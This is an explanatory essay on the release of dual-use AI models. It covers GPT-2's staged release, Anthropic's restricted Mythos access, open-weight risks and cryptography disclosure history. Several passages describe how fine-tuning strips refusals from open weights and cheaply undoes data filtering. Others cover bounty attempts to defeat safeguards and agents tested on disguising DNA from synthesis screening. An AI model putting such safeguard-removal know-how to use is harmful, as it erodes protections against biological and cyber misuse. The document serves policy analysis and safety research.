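OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected for quality. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute found that versions of the model it had trained could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Teams at the universities of Texas and Oregon studied detection and bias.

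OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. The company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The gap matters because most text online is written by people. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 out of every million, and even at 0.1% it would flag 1,000.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no cases of such use. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI could not observe what people did with copies they had downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

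### Two students and a cloud computer

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers of similar models followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face chose not to release a large version of its own model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. A student who had reportedly reproduced GPT-2 with computing power from Google also kept his copy private, partly to set a norm for later dual-use models, according to *Pretrained AI Models* (2019).

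This restraint lasted only as long as everyone who had a copy held back. Between the August and November stages, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator, and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, which Google covered. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests of predicting text. They argued that secrecy gave little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect the output of large models.

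OpenAI's last stage therefore held back very little. Anyone could already download a model of that size, and the 774-million-parameter version, public since August, was nearly as persuasive. Cornell's readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two larger versions as a reason to release the full model. It also acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

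During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, researchers measured how convincing machine-written news was and how well software could detect it, which hardly anyone had done before. But the delay provided little protection. The detector came out with the full model, so nobody could install it beforehand, and it was not accurate enough to work alone. No wave of misuse followed the full release, so it is also hard to argue that the delay prevented one.

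### Publicity, or an obstacle to research?

Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be seeking media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before any outside academics could. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, and independent researchers had no way to check them.

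EFF also objected to OpenAI's description of its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. People's willingness to believe false text has no maker who could fix it, and in February OpenAI had given no date for publication. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed itself to a date. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he argued that only physically destructive technologies need lasting restriction. Deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. (Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies here: people who learn to distrust everything will doubt true reports too.)

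Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm, VentureBeat reported.

Showing the model to journalists first certainly looks like a search for publicity. OpenAI's later conduct fits that explanation less well, since it funded months of unglamorous work on detection and then released the model for free. The complaint about research was fair in February, and the partnerships answered only part of it because OpenAI chose the partners. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about details of the model but never succeeded. Their reconstruction of the training data became a standard resource. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in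 April 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### From staging to hosted access

A staged release controls only when a model's weights become public. Once OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights, it had no further control over them. In June 2020 it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. Toby Shevlane, co-author of the analysis of attackers and defenders, later proposed the term *structured access* for this kind of arrangement. It has since become the most common form of release for notable models.

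Unlike staging, hosting a model lets its developer monitor use and refuse or withdraw access after launch. The developer can then base a claim to have seen no misuse on some observation, and can tighten the rules when someone finds a way around them, though it cannot retrieve answers the model has already given.

This arrangement has a weakness in security work, because a request for a model to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from someone who maintains the program or someone planning to attack it. One solution is to find out who is asking.

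In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users who prove their identity with a photograph of a government document meet fewer refusals in security work (Willison, 2026). On 14 April the company extended it to thousands of verified professionals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse software without the source code. In May it added the newer GPT-5.5 to the programme and began a limited preview of a more permissive version, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI was mostly relaxing the rules for vetted users of models that it also offered more widely, whereas Anthropic withheld its model from everyone except vetted users.

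### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a few weeks after a data leak revealed its existence. It was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

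Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products. Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

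This was a defender-first window, though Anthropic set no closing date. In Commey's model, the success of such a window depends heavily on how fast defenders put protection in place. Glasswing gives some idea of that speed.

The roughly 50 partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Companies that could repair their own code made good progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

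Work on open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 projects for flaws, sent many of the results to outside security firms for checking, and reported flaws to the maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserved the May figures for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) published the later figures on its dashboard.

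| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Known fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

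The 90-day explanation no longer holds for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no known fix after more than five months. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, while the number of known fixes grew by about 23 a week. Unannounced fixes and false alarms would narrow this gap, but they would have to be very common to close it. A released fix also protects only the users who install it, and attackers with a model of this class can write attacks quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public.

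This is mostly because maintainers are overloaded. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and someone who understands the program has to check the report, write the fix and make sure nothing else breaks. Anthropic's money mainly paid for running the model, which was not the bottleneck. The same update reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

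### Can outsiders trust the figures?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he said that news outlets had repeated the company's claims uncritically, and that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought the data looked suspicious, noted that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

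Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers. It has also published a ledger that should allow checks later. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. A match shows that Anthropic wrote the description before publishing the hash and has not changed it since, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

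Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the ledger about five months after the launch. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and considers Claude a valuable tool for finding them. He found that Anthropic's numbers were inconsistent. For example, the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Claude also overrated severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

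Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of inaccuracy, since fixes take a long time and the 247 made up only 9% of the ledger. His evidence on severity is stronger, and Anthropic's own figures from May support it. Of the findings rated high or critical by Mythos Preview that reviewers checked, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Headlines about thousands of critical flaws therefore overstated the danger, although the corrected number is still large.

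The evidence on whether Mythos was better than its rivals is mixed. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but the second search may also have had better tools and more staff. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier was writing about finding flaws rather than carrying out attacks, so he and the institute could both be right. If he is right, most defenders could have started with models already on sale, and the strongest reason for withholding Mythos was its skill at attack.

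### Public release and the defenders outside

On 2 June Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200. The new organisations came from industries including power and healthcare, but Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

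The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a public release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that, eighteen days later, Anthropic's head of product management said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it was now more confident in its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards for a reward and found no universal method. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week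 before. The safeguards may well have been nearly ready in May, and the company had commercial reasons not to wait.

The public release changed less for defenders outside the programme than it seemed to. They could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming, but the safeguards generally sent their requests for advanced security work to the weaker model. Anthropic argues that Glasswing protects these defenders indirectly, since a repaired browser or operating system is safer for everyone who uses it. This is true of widely shared software, but Glasswing does much less for a hospital with old, custom-built systems, or for a volunteer who gets a list of flaws but has no time to fix them.

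In October, Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Any qualifying security team can apply. The temporary head start has become a permanent system in which the company decides who may use which capabilities. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 ended when it published the full weights, whereas Anthropic can keep its restrictions for as long as it likes. However, they will stop hindering attackers once someone else offers a comparable model without them.

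Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview soon. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, comparable open-weight models would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. On 2 November, more than 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix.

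## What can be held back when model weights are made public?

Anthropic can still tighten its restrictions on Claude Mythos 5, but a developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterward, and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. If testers discover a serious danger only after the release, the developer can warn people and help them prepare, but the model stays in circulation.

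Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are public. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw once for every user. The publisher of open weights can offer a corrected version, but users must choose to switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy. Licence terms do little against people who ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

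### Why built-in refusals protect less

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first phase in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This second phase changes how the model responds but removes little of that knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that the existing ones failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training compared with the original.

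Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to remove the safeguards themselves because, as Tse and colleagues note, one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. A company can also erode the safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model on harmless data for its own business.

Developers who want to publish weights have therefore looked for precautions that they can complete before the release.

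### Testing a deliberately worsened version

In August 2025 OpenAI, which had kept GPT-3 behind an API, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker would alter the model first.

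Their imagined attacker had skilled engineers, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared it with three leading Chinese open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model would, for example, give novices real help in creating known biological threats.

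In biology, the worsened model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further biology tests with OpenAI, found that the worsened model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. No version could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, and most failures came from general problems such as wasting time or giving up too early. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worsened versions fell short of High capability.

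This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, though it errs in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. But their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had removed from the training data, so a patient attacker might get further. The test also used the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will still be available to people with the methods of 2030. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

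OpenAI also gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases. Because small increases can add up, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't reveal knowledge the model never learned, so developers can try to hold back hazardous knowledge by leaving it out of the training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The cut made little difference. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

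O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a second program restored harmless documents in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. To avoid handling real weapons information, they tested the models with a standard set of questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

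On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated text, a rival safeguard soon failed, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge.

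However, the filtered models could still use information given in the prompt. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. A second safeguard, applied after pretraining, blocked the models from using these passages, but it failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. The experiment used small, text-only models that were weaker than others of their size, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

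The cost of reversing the filter depends on what the attacker already has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding suitable text. The research dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons material would be harder to assemble. They published their models and code but withheld the text their filters removed.

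Later work may make attacks harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text during pretraining. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore it in a model with one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement if it holds for bigger models and for dangerous subjects.

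O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents. It has worked poorly against toxic language, which a model can produce without special knowledge. Hacking is probably a hard case too, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove them without ruining the model for people who fix software.

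*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same methods can suppress any information a government or company dislikes. Filtering or manipulating a public dataset may even affect models built by developers who don't know it was altered. This is a good reason to publish what kinds of material a filter removes, even when the material itself has to stay private.

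### Keeping the full version behind identity checks

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers. One answer is to make two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the capable version by adding the missing material to the filtered one at reasonable cost, rather than training it from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training and removes that part from the public copy.

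O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third option, in which a company connects a filtered model to a restricted database when a trusted user logs in. This uses a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information someone supplies. All these designs let the developer publish weights, but the full version or the database has to stay on computers the developer controls. Checking identity before a download would protect much less, because an approved user could pass on a copy.

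Identity checks can also determine who gets access to a model first. The Chinese developer Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but the restrictions on who could use the model ended once the weights were public.

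### Biological models

Specialised biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, but the same capabilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus. These models are much smaller than leading language models, and their makers typically publish the weights.

The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was likewise trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering "the safeguard of choice" for biological models, but until their study nobody had properly tested how well it withstands fine-tuning.

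They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As intended, filtering reduced the largest model's correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left its predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The loss was greater in larger models, but most of it was in one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families had hardly any.

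The protection was also cheap to remove. Even for the largest model, fine-tuning restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing. A shortage of suitable text might still stop someone attacking a language model, but the sequences missing from a protein model's training data are available in public scientific databases. A filter may deter casual users, but someone with the training to misuse a protein model could probably fine-tune it too.

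General-purpose models have meanwhile become good at laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and disguising a DNA sequence from the checks that synthesis companies run on orders. Biologists with programming experience did the same tasks, and every model did better than the median biologist except when it refused. The biologists may have been at a disadvantage because they had to write code for work they would normally do with dedicated software.

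On the disguise task, three of the closed models refused every time. The two open-weight models hardly ever refused, and one of them, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.44 out of 1, twice the biologists' average. Liu and colleagues recommend blocking this capability in all models. They would offer the other two capabilities in tiers, giving accredited researchers more access than the public after an identity check. They were similarly selective in their own paper, reporting the scores but omitting the instructions they gave the agents for the disguise task.

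The proposal fits hosted models well. For open weights, the developer would have to remove a capability before release, and the protein experiments suggest how quickly others might restore it. The proposal would also need support from nearly all developers, since Kimi K2.5 is already public.

### Misuse that has already happened

The danger from open models in biology is still a forecast, but the misuse of open models to make sexual images of real people is already common and partly visible. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai for altered versions of open image generators. They counted nearly 35,000 variants made to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022.

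The Oxford researchers examined about 2,000 of the variants more closely and found that 96% depicted women. They saw no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Most were actresses, musicians or internet personalities, but one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Making a variant required a small set of photographs, a consumer computer and very little time.

The study is strong evidence that the tools are widespread but weaker evidence about the amount of abuse. It doesn't measure how many sexual images people made, and one download can produce any number of them. Most variants did not advertise a sexual purpose, and only 14.5% of those labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai had the tag "sexy". Labels probably understate the intent, because the site prohibits suggestive images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to be discreet. The researchers generated no images,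 for ethical reasons, and could not see privately shared models.

None of the precautions tried on language models would have helped much here. Even if a developer leaves every photograph of a woman out of the training data, the person making the variant supplies new ones. Better base models also made the problem worse. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model. By December, 44% of the small add-on models for Flux on Civitai targeted real people.

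Hosting sites have some power after a release. Hugging Face prohibits depictions of people without their consent and had far fewer of these variants. Civitai's rules mainly covered the images displayed on the site, so a model that could produce sexual pictures could stay if its sample images were decent. But Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no variants that broke it. A single user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, so banning a few people might have slowed the supply considerably.

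### How far open models lag behind

The precautions for language models would matter less if open models were too weak to be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI got a similar result with its own index of cyber capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

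In December the AI Security Institute reported that an open model had caught up at hacking with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted partners in June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's limited release. Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulation. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

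These estimates cover only hacking, and performance on simulated networks doesn't translate directly into success against real ones. Still, two organisations using different tests both estimate the delay at roughly half a year. The gap has broadly held since July, but attackers benefit as open models improve, whether or not closed models stay ahead.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

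The companies behind the leading open models have good reasons to keep releasing them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) links the growth of Chinese open models to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. A country that might lose access to foreign technology gains from models that anyone can run, adapt and make cheaper. Chinese policy favoured openness before the restrictions, and at the country's main AI conference in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open-source development. Open release also attracts outside developers, who improve a company's models for free.

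Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied language-model code projects for further work much more often around major American policy announcements, while American developers' activity hardly changed. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because Chinese models were also improving quickly in those years.

American researchers cite Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do, and researchers at American companies use them too, but American patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave these models out for legal and political reasons, and that patents therefore understate how much American business relies on them. The United States has begun to promote its own alternatives. Nvidia and other companies argue that American leadership depends on widely used open models, and the Department of Energy has started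 an initiative to develop open models for science.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

When the leading developer withholds its weights, it delays public access to the capability by roughly the length of its lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an open model with comparable skill at cyberattacks was available by November. Seven months is long enough to repair a browser, but most of the open-source projects that had received Anthropic's reports needed longer.

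A developer behind the frontier prevents much less misuse by holding back, because attackers can use the open models that already exist. Even careful filtering likewise withholds nothing from an attacker who can download an unfiltered model of the same quality, so filtering protects society only if most developers near the frontier do it.

AI companies had no common standard for releasing model weights in 2025. Özcan and colleagues observed that one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta released its most advanced open models that year without publishing an assessment of them against its own published safety framework. Voluntary frameworks can still influence other companies. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a company committed to open weights can accept a delay, even when rivals are close behind.

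A developer that withholds weights also loses customers, because those who want weights will get them elsewhere. This gives a careful company a reason to publish a tested and filtered model instead of leaving those customers to less careful competitors. The argument is reasonable as long as the company does the testing, but companies could also use it to excuse almost any release.

### The case for openness and the case for tiers

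Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. Some research on how models work internally, including safety research, requires direct access to the weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and a language community that large firms ignore can adapt one for itself. Open weights also give users an alternative to hosted models, whose suppliers can raise prices, change the model or cut them off. Because nobody can recall the weights, users are protected from losing access. The people who most need this protection may be those a vetting programme would turn away, such as independent researchers or citizens of a rival country.

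Supporters of tiers can accept nearly all of this and still object to publishing everything at once. A hospital doesn't need a model that can disguise dangerous DNA, and many safety researchers can work with a filtered model, a slightly older one or supervised access to the weights. A developer that waits can still publish next year if the fears prove unfounded, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that future models will be safe, because every generation can do things that the last one could not. And those who bear the harm, like the women in the Oxford study, often had no say in the release. Özcan and colleagues would therefore make a model's openness depend on how well its developer has shown that it is safe.

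The case for tiers is strongest in fields such as biology, where few people need the dangerous knowledge and a developer can try to separate it from the rest. It is weaker in cybersecurity, because defenders everywhere need much the same skills as attackers, and a vetting programme will miss many defenders. The most a developer can do for them may be to delay releasing the weights by some months.

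## What do the disclosure rules of computer security and cryptography show?

The value of a months-long delay in disclosure depends on how people use the time. Cryptographers (who design and break codes) and computer-security researchers have argued about such delays since the 1970s. They have tried legal threats, voluntary review, fixed deadlines and, in 2026, a mathematical proof that a secret exists.

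### The dispute of 1977

Until the mid-1970s, almost all advanced cryptography in the United States was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message to a person but only that person can decrypt it. They had used no secret material, but according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency still regarded the technique as classified.

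In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on the subject. He warned that papers on cryptography might break the laws on exporting arms. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. (A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.)

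The letter had some effect. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Ronald Rivest of MIT stopped sending out copies of his paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Rivest was one of the three inventors of RSA, a workable form of public-key cryptography. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman gave his students' talks that October while they stood beside him on stage, because a long court case would have been harder on them than on a professor. The government prosecuted nobody, and Rivest's group resumed its mailings.

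The government also tried secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office told him he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within the year, after public protests.

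The NSA had good reasons to worry. Published research could lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency could not break, or show them that their existing codes were weak. It could also expose weaknesses in American equipment, some of which had been in use since shortly after the Second World War. Hellman argued that businesses and private citizens were starting to depend on computers and would need codes of their own. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in the week of Meyer's letter, went to California to find out why academics cared about the subject. He learned that they were working on the security of commercial computers, a problem his agency had barely noticed.

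The law gave Inman little help. A Justice Department memorandum of May 1978 concluded that using the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from publishing was unconstitutional (quoted in Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Inman then sought a new law, but the agency's own history describes it as "dead on arrival" in Congress, so he had to rely on persuasion.

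### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. Most members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and one was the NSA's chief lawyer. Early in 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. It rejected compulsory review partly because its members had been unable to judge for themselves how much secrecy was needed.

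Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the agency should protect the country by staying ahead of other researchers.

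By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. Landau, writing at about the same time, counted 35 papers and reported that the agency requested "minor changes" in two cases. Pierce nonetheless judged the system a failure, quoting the journalist James Bamford's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. But many researchers did not submit their papers, and the agency had no way to know what they were about to publish.

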